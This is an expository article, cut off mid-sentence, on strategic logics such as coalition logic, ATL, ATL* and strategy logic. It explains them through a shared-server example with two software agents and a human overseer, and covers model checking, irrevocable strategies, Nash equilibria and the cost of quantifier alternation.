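# Strategic logics for specifying what AI agents, their opponents and their human overseers can guarantee

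## What does it mean to say that an agent can guarantee something?

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what an agent, or a group of agents, can bring about no matter what everyone else does. An agent is any party that makes choices in the system, whether a program, a person, or the environment, which is everything outside the system that can affect it. Computer scientists developed these languages for hardware and software that must work correctly in surroundings they do not control, and have since applied them to robot teams, auctions, voting protocols and the human supervision of software. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) describes ATL and its larger variant ATL* as among the most widely used formalisms for reasoning about multi-agent systems.

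Suppose two software agents, *a* and *b*, share a server, and a human operator, H, watches it. "Sooner or later the server will serve *a*" is true if this happens in every possible course of events. "The server may serve *a*" is true if it happens in at least one. "Agent *a* can make sure that the server serves it, whatever *b* and H do" is stronger than the second claim, because a lucky run of events is not enough to make it true, but weaker than the first, because *a* may have the means and decide not to use them.

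Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, connect this to the difference between closed and open systems. The state of a closed system completely determines its behaviour, whereas the behaviour of an open system also depends on what its environment does. For an open system, it is natural to ask whether the system can make its choices so that a property holds whatever the environment does.

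### The shared server

The server has four states: idle, served_a, served_b and jam. In idle, *a* and *b* each choose to wait or to request. In jam, only H has a choice, between the moves reset and none.

| State | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | *a* waits, *b* waits | idle |
| idle | *a* requests, *b* waits | served_a |
| idle | *a* waits, *b* requests | served_b |
| idle | *a* requests, *b* requests | jam |
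| served_a | no choice | idle |
| served_b | no choice | idle |
| jam | H plays reset | idle |
| jam | H plays none | jam |

A model like this is called a concurrent game structure. Alur and colleagues define it as a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, a list of the basic propositions true in each state, at least one available move for every agent in every state, and a function that gives one next state for each combination of moves. "Concurrent" means that the agents move at the same time, so in idle neither *a* nor *b* sees the other's choice before making its own. An agent with nothing to decide has exactly one move. Each combination of moves gives one transition, so there are 2 × 2 × 1 transitions in idle, one in each served state and 1 × 1 × 2 in jam, for a total of 8.

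A structure is turn-based if at most one agent has a real choice in every state. Alur and colleagues describe a train at a railway crossing this way. The train asks to enter, the controller grants, denies or delays the request, and a train with permission either enters or gives the permission up. The shared server is not turn-based, because idle gives more than one agent a real choice at the same time.

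### Paths, and what they leave out

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it, such as idle, served_a, idle, served_a and so on. Temporal logic describes paths with four operators. X p ("next") is true of a path if p holds in the second state, F p ("eventually") if p holds now or at some later point, and G p ("always") if p holds at every point. p U q ("until") is true if q holds at some point and p holds at every point before that. Branching-time logics, the standard one being CTL (computation tree logic), add two path quantifiers that turn a property of paths into a property of a state. E means that some path from the state has the property, and A means that every path does. In idle, EF served_a is true and AF served_a is false, since both agents might wait for ever.

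The choice of quantifier changes what a formula requires. In an overview of temporal logics for games, Laroussinie contrasts the requirement that an alarm must follow every problem with the much weaker one that an alarm could follow it. On the server, AG (jam → EF idle) is true because after any jam there is some way back to idle. AG (jam → AF idle) is false because H might play none for ever.

Neither formula specifies who gets the server out of a jam. Suppose an engineer takes the reset button away from H and gives it to *a*. The states and the arrows between them stay the same, so every formula built from E, A and the temporal operators keeps its truth value, but H can no longer undo a jam. Alur and colleagues give a similar example in which a process controls a variable x and its environment controls a variable y. In one version, the environment sets y independently of how the process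 sets x in that step. In the other, it can react to the new value of x within the step. Both versions allow exactly the same paths, but only in the second can the environment ensure that x and y are always equal.

### Strategies and their outcomes

The definition still needs a notion of strategy. *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games* (Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga, 2015) uses the classical one from game theory, a conditional plan that prescribes an action for every situation that may arise. What counts as a situation depends on how much the agent remembers. A strategy with perfect recall assigns a move to each finite history of states, while a memoryless strategy assigns a move to each state, regardless of how the system got there. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses memoryless strategies,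 partly because they are the ones that matter for practical verification tools.

The difference matters when *a* and *b* want to share the server fairly, so that it serves each of them again and again. With memoryless strategies, each always makes the same move in idle, so every visit to idle ends the same way and the server only ever serves at most one of them. If they remember whom it served last, they can take turns. In Najib's version, two warehouse robots must collect pallets from two loading bays, both at the same bay at any one time, while other traffic sometimes blocks the aisle. No memoryless joint plan keeps both bays in service, but a controller that remembers only the last bay served does. For goals with a single temporal operator, such as "eventually p", however, Alur and colleagues note that memoryless strategies do as well as any others, and for more complicated temporal goals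 on a finite structure, finite memory is enough.

A coalition is any set of agents whose choices are considered together, and a joint strategy assigns a strategy to each member. A coalition can have powers that none of its members has alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the example of the Treaty of Rome, which gave the six founding states 17 votes in total and required 12 to pass an act proposed by the European Commission. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, so they could pass such an act together, but no state could pass or block one alone.

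The outcome set for a starting state and a coalition's joint strategy contains every path from that state on which the members follow their strategies and all other agents make any moves available to them. If *b* adopts the strategy "always request" and the system starts in idle, the outcome set includes paths that alternate between idle and served_b, paths that get stuck in jam, and many mixtures of the two, but no path that passes through served_a.

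**A coalition can guarantee a property in a state if it has a joint strategy such that every path in the outcome set from that state has the property.** The same strategy must work against every reply from the other agents. Laroussinie points out that ordinary temporal logics cannot easily express this, because it needs an existential quantifier over one side's actions followed by a universal quantifier over the other side's.

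The two path quantifiers are the extreme cases of what a coalition can guarantee. A joint strategy for all the agents leaves a single path, so "everyone together can guarantee p" is equivalent to "some path has p". The empty coalition controls no choices, so its outcome set contains all paths and it can guarantee only what holds on every path.

### What the agents on the server can do

Starting from idle, *a* cannot obtain service against *b*'s will. If *b* always requests, the server serves *b* when *a* waits, and a jam occurs when *a* also requests. Adding H to the coalition does not help, since H can only bring the system back to idle, where *b* requests again. If *b* cooperates, *a* can obtain service in one step.

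Together, *a* and *b* can avoid jams by taking turns or by never requesting. Either can also do it alone from idle, because a jam takes two requests. But to avoid jams alone, *a* must wait every time, so the server will never serve *a*.

Only H can undo a jam, and H can do it in one step. If H plays none for ever, *a* and *b* stay stuck whatever they do.

H cannot prevent a jam, because H has no choice to make in idle and two simultaneous requests there lead directly to jam. H can guarantee only that no jam lasts beyond the first opportunity to reset it. If *a* and *b* both request on every visit to idle, the jams will keep recurring.

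These are worst-case guarantees. Bulling and colleagues explain that the approach treats all agents outside the coalition as one collective adversary, however rational they really are. So the first "no" means that *b* can shut *a* out, but the model contains no information about whether *b* has any reason to do so.

When a coalition cannot guarantee something, the remaining agents may also be unable to guarantee the opposite. In idle, *a* cannot guarantee that the next state is a served state, because *b* might wait if *a* waits and request if *a* requests. But *b* and H cannot guarantee that the next state is *not* a served state, since *a* might do the opposite of whatever *b* does. Each side would need to know the other's move first. Laroussinie shows the same for rock-paper-scissors, where no player has a strategy that is certain to win a round, or even one that is certain to avoid losing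 it. In turn-based structures, however, one side or the other always has a winning strategy.

### Model checking

We can answer such questions by hand for four states, but for larger models we want a program. Model checking is the task of deciding by algorithm whether a model satisfies a formula. In the formulation of Alur and colleagues, the input is a concurrent game structure and a formula, and the output is the set of states in which the formula is true. For "H can guarantee that the next state is idle", the output is served_a, served_b and jam. The served states qualify because only idle can follow them, and jam qualifies because of the reset. For "H can guarantee that the system is in idle now or at some later point", the output is all four states.

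Engineers rarely describe a real system by listing its states. He and colleagues stress that a description with n yes-or-no variables can represent as many as 2^n states (more than a billion when n is 30), so an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states may be slow relative to the length of the description.

A guarantee that holds whatever the other agents do covers only the moves the model gives them. If *b* could in fact send the server a command that disables the reset button, and the modeller left that move out, then "H can undo a jam" would be true in the model even though the real H could not guarantee it.

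### Where the idea came from

Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the game-like view, which is older than the logics, to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. A reactive system, such as a circuit or a communication protocol, keeps turning a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs, with no natural end point. Church's problem is to construct such a system automatically from a logical specification. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment picks the inputs and the system picks the outputs, and the system wins if the whole infinite sequence meets the specification. A winning strategy is an implementation that is certain to be correct. Finkbeiner's running example is an arbiter, a circuit that must answer every request from two clients without ever granting both at once. One solution ignores the requests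 and grants access to the clients alternately, much as *a* and *b* do when they take turns.

Control engineers reached a similar idea by another route. In their 1989 survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham divide a system's events into those a supervisor can disable and those it cannot, such as a machine breakdown or a lost packet. A supervisor is a rule that determines, from the history of events so far, which events may happen next. In one example, a cat and a mouse are in a maze, and the supervisor can close every door but one. It must keep the animals from ever being in the same room, always leave both a way home, and otherwise restrict them as little as possible. The solution lets either animal leave home, then shuts the other in until the first returns.

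In both of these traditions, the game stayed outside the formula. Researchers wrote specifications in existing languages and then defined separately, for each kind of problem, what it meant for an open system to meet them. *Alternating Temporal Logic*, a 1997 symposium paper by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, proposed putting the game into the language itself. It replaced the quantifiers E and A with a single one, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A now stands for a coalition. The full version allowed any number of agents in place of one system and one environment. As Finkbeiner describes it, the practical gain is that someone with a new question about what a system can enforce can write it as a formula and give it to a model checker, instead of devising a new algorithm.

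## How do coalition logic and ATL state what a group can enforce?

Coalition logic is the simplest of the strategic logics, because it covers only one step. Pauly (1999) proposed it in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* as propositional logic with one extra operator. The formula [C]φ is true in a state if the members of coalition C have moves, one each, that make φ true in the next state whatever the other agents do. On the shared server, [H]idle is true in jam because H can reset, and [*a*]served_a is false in idle because *b* might also request.

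Earlier logics of action suited a single agent, linking each state to the states that the agent could bring about. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, explains why giving each agent its own links is not enough when several act at once. In the state idle, *a* would have a link to served_a and *b* would have a link to served_b, but the links would not determine the next state if both request. Coalition logic instead makes the next state depend on the combination of moves.

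### What each coalition can force

A coalition can force a set of states if it can ensure that the next state is in that set. It can then also force any set that contains that one. An effectivity function lists the sets that each coalition can force. Pauly took the idea from social choice theory, where the agents are voters trying to force an election result. The table gives the smallest sets that each coalition can force for the server in idle.

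| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force from idle |
|---|---|
| *a* | {idle, served_b} by waiting, {served_a, jam} by requesting |
| *b* | {idle, served_a} by waiting, {served_b, jam} by requesting |
| *a* and *b* | {idle}, {served_a}, {served_b}, {jam} |
| H, or nobody | the set of all four states |

Adding H to a coalition changes nothing in idle, because H has no choice there. The table also doesn't include the agents' preferences. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, points out that predicting what the agents will do requires knowing their preferences as well.

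Pauly's axioms describe what all such tables have in common. In the axioms, N is the set of all agents, ∅ is the empty coalition, ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and ⊥ is one that is always false.

- ¬[C]⊥: no coalition can force a contradiction.
- [C]⊤: every coalition can force what is true anyway.
- ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ: if φ is not certain to be false in the next state, all the agents together can make it true.
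- ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common: separate coalitions can combine their powers.

Coalition logic also has a rule that if φ → ψ is a theorem, so is [C]φ → [C]ψ. Pauly proved that these principles, added to propositional logic, are complete, meaning they suffice to derive every formula that is true in every state of every model.

The principle about combining powers is called superadditivity. In idle, *a* can force {served_a, jam} by requesting, and *b* can force {idle, served_a} by waiting. If *a* requests and *b* waits, the next state must be in both sets, so together they can force served_a, which neither can force alone. The coalitions must not overlap, because a shared member might have to make two different moves at once. For example, *a* can force {idle, served_b} by waiting and {served_a, jam} by requesting, but no state is in both sets.

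Superadditivity implies that if C can force φ, so can any coalition that contains C. The added agents can at least force ⊤, so the larger coalition can force φ ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to φ. Superadditivity also implies that if C can force φ, the remaining agents cannot force ¬φ, because otherwise all the agents together could force a contradiction, which is impossible.

Pauly also argued the converse, that any effectivity function meeting these conditions comes from some game with simultaneous moves. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini later corrected this by adding a condition for models with infinitely many states. The axioms did not need to change, because coalition logic cannot express the difference.

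The axioms depend on how the models work. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three assumptions behind the standard models and drops them all: agents always have a move available (seriality), the moves open to one agent do not depend on what the others are choosing at the same time (independence), and each full combination of moves has exactly one result (determinism). Superadditivity needs independence. If requests required a token that only one agent could use at a time, *a* and *b* might each have the option of using it, but they could not combine those options.

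### Why abilities do not chain

In standard modal logic, if φ and φ → ψ are both necessary, so is ψ. Abilities don't follow this rule. In idle, *a* can make sure, by requesting, that the next state is served_a or jam. It can also make sure, by waiting, that *if* the next state is served_a or jam, then it is served_a, because this conditional rules out only jam and waiting avoids a jam. Yet *a* cannot make sure that the next state is served_a. Wang (2026) explains in *A Logic of Inability* that the two guarantees may rely on different actions.

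The inference is safe when the conditional holds whatever anyone does, that is, when [∅](φ → ψ) is true. The empty coalition shares no members with C, so superadditivity combines this with [C]φ to give [C]ψ.

### From one step to whole paths

ATL extends the guarantee from the next state to the whole path. Alur and colleagues build its formulas from basic propositions such as jam, negation, disjunction, and the strategic forms ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ), where A is any coalition. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(⊤ U φ). A strategic formula is true in a state if, from that state, A can guarantee the temporal property that follows ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, in the sense already defined. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ therefore means the same as [A]φ, and coalition logic is the part of ATL that uses only X.

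Since φ may itself contain a strategic formula, ATL can express guarantees about guarantees. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(jam → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle) is true if, whatever anyone does, H can always force a move from jam to idle in one step.

Alur and colleagues show what ATL adds to CTL with the memory system of the Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer. Its verifiers wanted to exclude any state in which some processor *c* could never again access a memory cell. They had used the CTL formula AG(EF read ∧ EF write), which is true if, at every point, all the processors *together* can let *c* eventually read and can let it eventually write. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility". The other processors might still shut *c* out for ever. The ATL formula AG(⟨⟨c⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F write) expresses what Alur and colleagues call "adversarial possibility", which requires *c* to be able to read and to write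 eventually, whatever the other processors do. On the shared server, AG EF served_a is true, but AG ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F served_a is false, because *b* can request every time.

An adversarial guarantee also holds when engineers put a component into a larger system. If the component can reach φ against any environment, it can reach φ when other components make up that environment. EF φ does not guarantee this, because reaching φ may depend on behaviour that the other components never produce.

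Sometimes the worst case is too pessimistic. In the railway example of Alur and colleagues, the train cannot guarantee that it ever enters the crossing, because the controller might refuse for ever. Their variant Fair ATL excludes certain infinite paths, such as those on which the controller receives infinitely many requests but grants only finitely many. The train can then get in by asking again after every refusal. Similarly, if H must not leave a jam standing for ever, *a* can guarantee from jam that the server will return to idle.

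ATL* extends ATL by allowing any combination of temporal operators after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩(GF served_a ∧ GF served_b) is true if *a* and *b* have one joint strategy under which the server serves each of them infinitely often. In ATL, each ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩ covers a single temporal operator, so separate formulas about service for *a* and service for *b* don't show whether one strategy provides both. Alur and colleagues give another example that ATL cannot express, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG ¬req ∨ GF grant), which means that *a* can enforce that either requests eventually stop or grants occur infinitely often.

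Even within ATL, the choice of basic operators affects what can be expressed. "φ releases ψ" means that ψ must hold up to and including the first point at which φ holds, and forever if φ never does. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) shows that ATL with this operator can express properties that the original ATL cannot. However, if a formula with release is true in one model and false in another, some formula of the original ATL also distinguishes the two models. Laroussinie includes release in the definition of ATL.

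### Computing the answer

The algorithm of Alur and colleagues checks an ATL formula by finding the set of states in which each subformula is true, starting with the smallest. It follows the standard CTL algorithm except for one operation. The CTL algorithm finds the states that have at least one transition into a set S, whereas the ATL algorithm computes Pre(A, S), the states in which coalition A has a joint move that forces the next state into S. Laroussinie calls these the controllable predecessors of S.

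This one-step operator is enough for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ. For the other forms, the algorithm repeats it:

1. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ, start with the states where φ is true. Add all their controllable predecessors, then the controllable predecessors of the enlarged set, and so on until nothing new appears. States added in round n are those from which A can reach φ within n steps, but not sooner.
2. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ, again start with the states where φ is true. Remove every state from which A cannot force the next state to be in the current set, and repeat until nothing more drops out.
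3. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ), start with the states where ψ is true and proceed as for F, but add only states where φ is true.

The process must end because there are finitely many states and each set only grows or only shrinks. Here are three examples on the shared server.

| Round | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F idle | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬jam | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | idle | idle, served_a, served_b | idle, served_a, served_b |
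| 1 | all four states | served_a, served_b | idle, served_a, served_b |
| 2 | all four states | none | idle, served_a, served_b |

For ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F idle, the other three states join the set in round 1, because from each of them H can guarantee that the next state is idle. For ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬jam, idle drops out in round 1, because two requests cause a jam and H cannot prevent them. The served states drop out in round 2, because they lead to idle, which is no longer in the set. For ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬jam, nothing drops out, because *a* can wait in idle.

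The computation also yields a memoryless strategy for the coalition if one records the move that brings each state into the set or keeps it there. This move is reset in jam in the first example and wait in idle in the third.

The same algorithm handles nested formulas by evaluating the inner ones first. To check ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(jam → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle), it first finds that ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle is true in served_a, served_b and jam. The implication is then true in all four states, so the computation for G starts with all four and removes none. Pauly (2001) defines lasting ability by the same kind of repetition. A coalition can maintain a property if the property holds now and the coalition can force a next state from which it can still maintain the property. Repeated one-step forcing in this form is not enough for ATL*, and checking ATL* formulas takes far more computation.

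### What a coalition cannot do

H cannot guarantee the absence of jams in any state, and in this case the other agents can cause a jam. But when one side cannot guarantee an outcome, the other side cannot always prevent it, as we saw with the served states.

ATL can express the same kind of example. In idle, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(idle ∨ jam) and ⟨⟨b,H⟩⟩X¬(idle ∨ jam) are both false, because the next state is idle or jam exactly when *a* and *b* make the same move. Both formulas are also false with *a* and *b* exchanged, so neither agent can determine whether the next state is idle or jam.

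"A cannot ensure φ" and "the others can ensure not φ" differ in the order of their quantifiers. The first means that for every choice by A, the others have a reply that may make φ false, and this reply can depend on A's choice. The second means that the others have a single choice that makes φ false whatever A does. Wang proves that the first does not imply the second, using matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ.

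Wang adds an explicit operator for "C is unable to ensure φ" to coalition logic. It is an abbreviation for ¬[C]φ and adds no expressive power, but it makes the laws of inability easier to examine:

- If a coalition cannot ensure something, no smaller part of it can. The reverse fails. Neither *a* nor *b* can force served_a alone, but together they can, so testing agents one at a time does not establish what they are unable to do as a group.
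- If a coalition cannot ensure a weak goal, it cannot ensure a stronger one. It may be unable to ensure the stronger goal and still able to ensure the weaker.
- A coalition may be unable to ensure φ and unable to ensure ψ, yet able to ensure "φ or ψ". In idle, *a* cannot force idle and cannot force served_b, but by waiting it forces one of the two.
- A coalition may be able to ensure φ and also able to ensure not φ, by choosing different moves.

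For the set of all agents, being unable to enforce φ is equivalent to the opposing ability to enforce ¬φ. If all the agents together cannot make φ true in the next state, then φ is certain to be false there.

Wang presents inability as the substance of safety guarantees, because a containment mechanism is trustworthy on account of the contained system's being unable to circumvent it. ¬[C]φ is often too weak for this purpose. In idle, *b* cannot *ensure* a jam, since *a* might wait, but a jam still occurs if both request. An engineer who wants to exclude jams needs a positive guarantee, such as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬jam or, better still, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬jam. The second would rule out jams whatever the agents choose, but it is false on this server.

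### Strategies that agents may abandon

The ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(¬jam ∧ ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F served_a) is true in idle because *a* can prevent jams by always waiting, and at every point along the way *a* and *b* together could get *a* served. But they could do so only if *a* stopped waiting, which would mean abandoning the strategy that prevents jams. The formula therefore doesn't mean that *a* can keep open the possibility of being served while following that strategy, although it seems to.

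The reason is that a nested ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ drops the strategies chosen by the outer one and lets agents choose again. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (2007), call the strategies of ATL revocable, because an agent is no longer bound by its strategy when we evaluate the strategy's goal. This is sometimes the right reading, since real agents change their plans, but it is wrong when the outer strategy stands for a program that somebody will install and leave running.

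Ågotnes and colleagues propose variants in which strategies are irrevocable. Under this reading the formula above is false in idle, because *a* can guarantee no jams only by waiting on every visit to idle, and while it waits nobody can get it served.

Ågotnes and colleagues observe that memory also becomes more important. The formula ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F(served_a ∧ ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F served_b) is true in idle under the standard reading, even with memoryless strategies, because *a* and *b* may choose a new strategy once the server has served *a*. It is false if they have to keep the same memoryless joint strategy, because the server then only ever serves one of them. With perfect recall, it is true again because they can commit at the start to taking turns.

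Irrevocable strategies bind an agent for good. Laroussinie describes a more flexible repair, ATL with strategy contexts, and motivates it with a server that handles requests from many clients. The designer wants one strategy for the server under which each client can get its own requests granted. ATL offers three ways to attempt this, and none of them works:

- ⟨⟨server⟩⟩ outside and ⟨⟨client⟩⟩ inside drops the server's strategy, so each client would have to obtain its grant even against the server.
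- ⟨⟨server⟩⟩ outside and ⟨⟨server, client⟩⟩ inside lets the server adopt a new strategy for each client.
- A single ⟨⟨server, all clients⟩⟩ assumes that the clients cooperate with one another.

A strategy context records the strategies that agents are currently following. In *ATLsc with partial observation* (2015), a quantifier that assigns new strategies to some agents leaves the others following their existing ones. The server's strategy therefore stays in force while each client looks for its own. *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) explains that if an inner quantifier names an agent that already has a strategy, the new strategy replaces the old one. Another operator releases agents from their strategies.

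This lets the notation show which reading of the formula about *a* and jams is meant. With an inner quantifier over *b* alone, *a* sticks to its strategy and *b* cannot get *a* served. With an inner quantifier over both *a* and *b*, *a* can choose again, and together they can get *a* served.

In ATL*, a nested quantifier also drops the path that led to the current state. Mogavero, Murano and Vardi, in *Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, define a version that keeps this history, so that agents can revise both their goals and their strategies in light of what has already happened.

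## What can strategy logic say that ATL cannot?

The ATL operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ expresses that a coalition has a joint strategy but does not name it, so the rest of the formula cannot assign that strategy to a different agent or compare it with an alternative. Some simple statements about the shared server require such an assignment or comparison.

Suppose *a* and *b* run identical copies of one program. Both see the same history, so they always make the same move. From idle, the next state is then idle or jam, and the same happens after any reset, so the server never serves anyone. The formula ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F served_a is still true, because it lets *a* and *b* follow different strategies, and ATL cannot require them to follow the same one.

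Or suppose that *b* must commit to one strategy under which *a* can choose either to get served again and again or to leave the server entirely to *b*. *b* could do this by waiting and requesting on alternate visits to idle. ATL* cannot express this requirement, for the same reason that ATL failed in the example of the server with many clients. Strategy contexts solve this problem, but they don't let two agents share a strategy.

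The best-known example is Nash equilibrium, in which each agent has a strategy and none can gain by changing only its own. A formula stating that an equilibrium exists has to compare the path on which every agent keeps to its strategy with the paths on which one agent deviates.

### Variables for strategies

Strategy logic (SL) can express all three statements because it has variables for strategies. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced the first version in 2007, for games in which two players take turns. In their logic, "*a* can guarantee ψ" becomes ∃x ∀y ψ(x,y), which means that *a* has a strategy x such that, for every strategy y of the other player, the resulting path satisfies ψ.

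Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011) object in *Reasoning About Strategies* that this logic does not let the two players share a strategy, and that neither can change strategy during play without forcing the other to change too. *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of strategy stealing, a classic argument about board games such as Hex. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then win by using that strategy, so the second player cannot have one. A logic can express this argument only if it lets one player take over the other's strategy.

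Mogavero, Murano and Vardi published a more general version in 2010 and later developed it with Perelli. It covers any number of agents moving at the same time, and it is the version that researchers now usually mean by SL. It adds three things to the temporal operators:

- ∃x, "there is a strategy x";
- ∀x, "for every strategy x";
- (a,x), "agent *a* follows strategy x", which is called a binding.

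Mogavero and colleagues write the quantifiers as ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and ⟦x⟧. *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (Gardy, Bouyer and Markey, 2017) uses ∃x and ∀x, which are harder to confuse with ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

Evaluating a formula requires a record of the strategy each variable stands for and the strategy each agent is following. A quantifier assigns a strategy to its variable. A binding (a,x) gives *a* the strategy stored under x, replacing any strategy *a* already had and leaving the other agents' strategies unchanged. Once every agent has a strategy, only one path is possible, and X, F, G and U describe that path. Each agent keeps its strategy as the path advances, until a new binding replaces it. These rules assume that every agent sees the whole history.

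Any agent can follow any strategy, so all agents need the same set of moves. On the server, move 1 can mean "request" for *a* and *b* and "reset" for H, and move 0 can mean "wait" and "none". ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F served_a then becomes

∃x ∃y ∀z (a,x)(b,y)(H,z) F served_a,

and the version for identical programs is

∃x ∀z (a,x)(b,x)(H,z) F served_a.

In idle, the first is true and the second is false.

### An equilibrium on the shared server

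Let *a*'s goal ψ_a be GF served_a, meaning that the server serves *a* infinitely often. Let ψ_b be GF served_b, and let H's goal ψ_H be GF idle, which rules out a jam that lasts for ever. With the formula that Mogavero and colleagues give for n agents, the existence of an equilibrium becomes:

∃x ∃y ∃z (a,x)(b,y)(H,z) [ ((∃u (a,u) ψ_a) → ψ_a) ∧ ((∃u (b,u) ψ_b) → ψ_b) ∧ ((∃u (H,u) ψ_H) → ψ_H) ]

Clause by clause, it reads:

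1. ∃x ∃y ∃z: there are strategies x, y and z
2. (a,x)(b,y)(H,z): such that, when *a* follows x, *b* follows y and H follows z,
3. (∃u (a,u) ψ_a) → ψ_a: if *a* could achieve its goal by switching to some strategy u while *b* and H carry on as before, then *a* already achieves it with x,
4. and the same holds for *b* and for H.

The formula is true in idle. If *a* and *b* take turns and H resets every jam, all three achieve their goals and have nothing to gain by changing strategy. But in another, much worse equilibrium, *a* and *b* request on every visit to idle and H resets every time. The server then never serves anyone, yet neither *a* nor *b* can improve matters alone, because the other will go on requesting. The formula establishes only that some equilibrium exists, and checking what holds in the equilibria is a separate task.

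Some games have no equilibrium. Mogavero and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors repeated until someone wins. Whatever strategies the two players choose, at least one player fails to win and could have won with a different strategy. The paper's formula covers only strategies without randomness, and goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. Quantitative versions of strategy logic handle goals that come in degrees, such as the profit from an auction.

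SL can also express requirements on a supervisor, an agent whose strategy affects whether the others reach their goals. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also titled *Reasoning About Strategies*, define two such requirements. "Equity governance" requires that if the supervisor could secure one agent's goal and could also secure another's, then its actual strategy secures both or neither. "Advancement governance" requires it to secure every goal that it could have secured, given what the others are doing.

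On the server, H can satisfy the first requirement by never resetting. After a jam, neither *a* nor *b* is served again, so they are treated equally, and if no jam occurs, H has no influence. The second requirement rules out this strategy, but H cannot always meet it. Suppose *a* and *b* both request at first, and then *a* gets the server for ever if H resets at once, while *b* gets it for ever if H delays. In that case H can secure either goal but not both.

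### What the generality costs

Model checking is still possible for all of SL. The time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the structure, according to Mogavero and colleagues, but its growth with the size of the formula is *non-elementary*, meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials bounds it. For n = 5, 2^n is 32, 2^(2^n) is about 4.3 billion, and 2^(2^(2^n)) has more than a billion digits.

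The height of the stack of exponentials depends on the number of switches between ∃ and ∀, called quantifier alternation. The algorithm of Mogavero and colleagues turns the formula into an automaton that reads trees of possible histories, and each step of eliminating strategy quantifiers can make the automaton exponentially larger. They also prove that the difficulty is inherent in the problem. With k alternations, it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using an amount of memory given by a stack of k exponentials.

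Their proof needs only one agent and two states, and the agent chooses at each step which state comes next. At any point on the path, a formula can bind the agent to a strategy x, and the next state then encodes a yes or a no. A strategy therefore encodes an infinite sequence of yeses and noes, and quantifying over strategies amounts to quantifying over such sequences. Sistla and colleagues had already shown that each further alternation of quantifiers over such sequences makes a temporal logic exponentially harder. So the difficulty comes from the formula and remains even without opponents.

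This is a worst case over formulas of any depth. The equilibrium formula has one alternation however many agents there are.

### Choices that depend on what never happens

In a formula that begins ∀x ∃y, the choice of y may depend on the entire strategy x, including the actions x prescribes after histories that never occur.

Suppose that *b* always waits, so that only *a* has a real choice in idle. Then for every strategy x for *a*, there is a strategy y that makes the opposite move to x on the first visit to idle and the same move as x on the second. This is true because anyone who knows all of x can write down a suitable y. But if x waits at first, y must request, so the second visit to idle comes after the history idle, idle under x and after idle, served_a, idle under y. The second move of y must therefore match the move x would make after idle, idle, a history that can no longer occur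 once y has requested.

Mogavero and colleagues prove with a similar example that some formulas are true only because of such dependences. A dependence is *behavioural* if y's move after each history depends only on x's move after that same history. With two moves and three histories there are 8 possible strategies, so there are 8^8, or 16,777,216, ways to choose a y for every x, but only 64 of them are behavioural.

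The application determines whether to allow the other dependences. It makes sense to let y depend on all of x if x is a program whose code the designer of y can read, but not if x is the behaviour of an opponent whom *a* can only watch. Gardy and colleagues therefore study restricted readings of SL, including one they call timeline dependence. Under this reading, the choice of y may also depend on the earlier moves of strategies that the formula quantifies later, since an agent could have observed those moves during play.

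Under the restricted readings, a formula and its negation can both fail, because neither has a suitable way of choosing the strategies. Gardy and colleagues identify a large fragment in which this cannot happen under timeline dependence. Model checking for that fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### Three fragments

Another approach keeps the standard meaning of formulas but restricts which formulas are allowed. Mogavero and colleagues define a *goal* as a binding for every agent followed by a temporal formula, such as (a,x)(b,y)(H,z) F served_a. Their fragments differ in what may follow a block of quantifiers.

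SL[NG], for "nested goals", allows goals inside other goals. An example is

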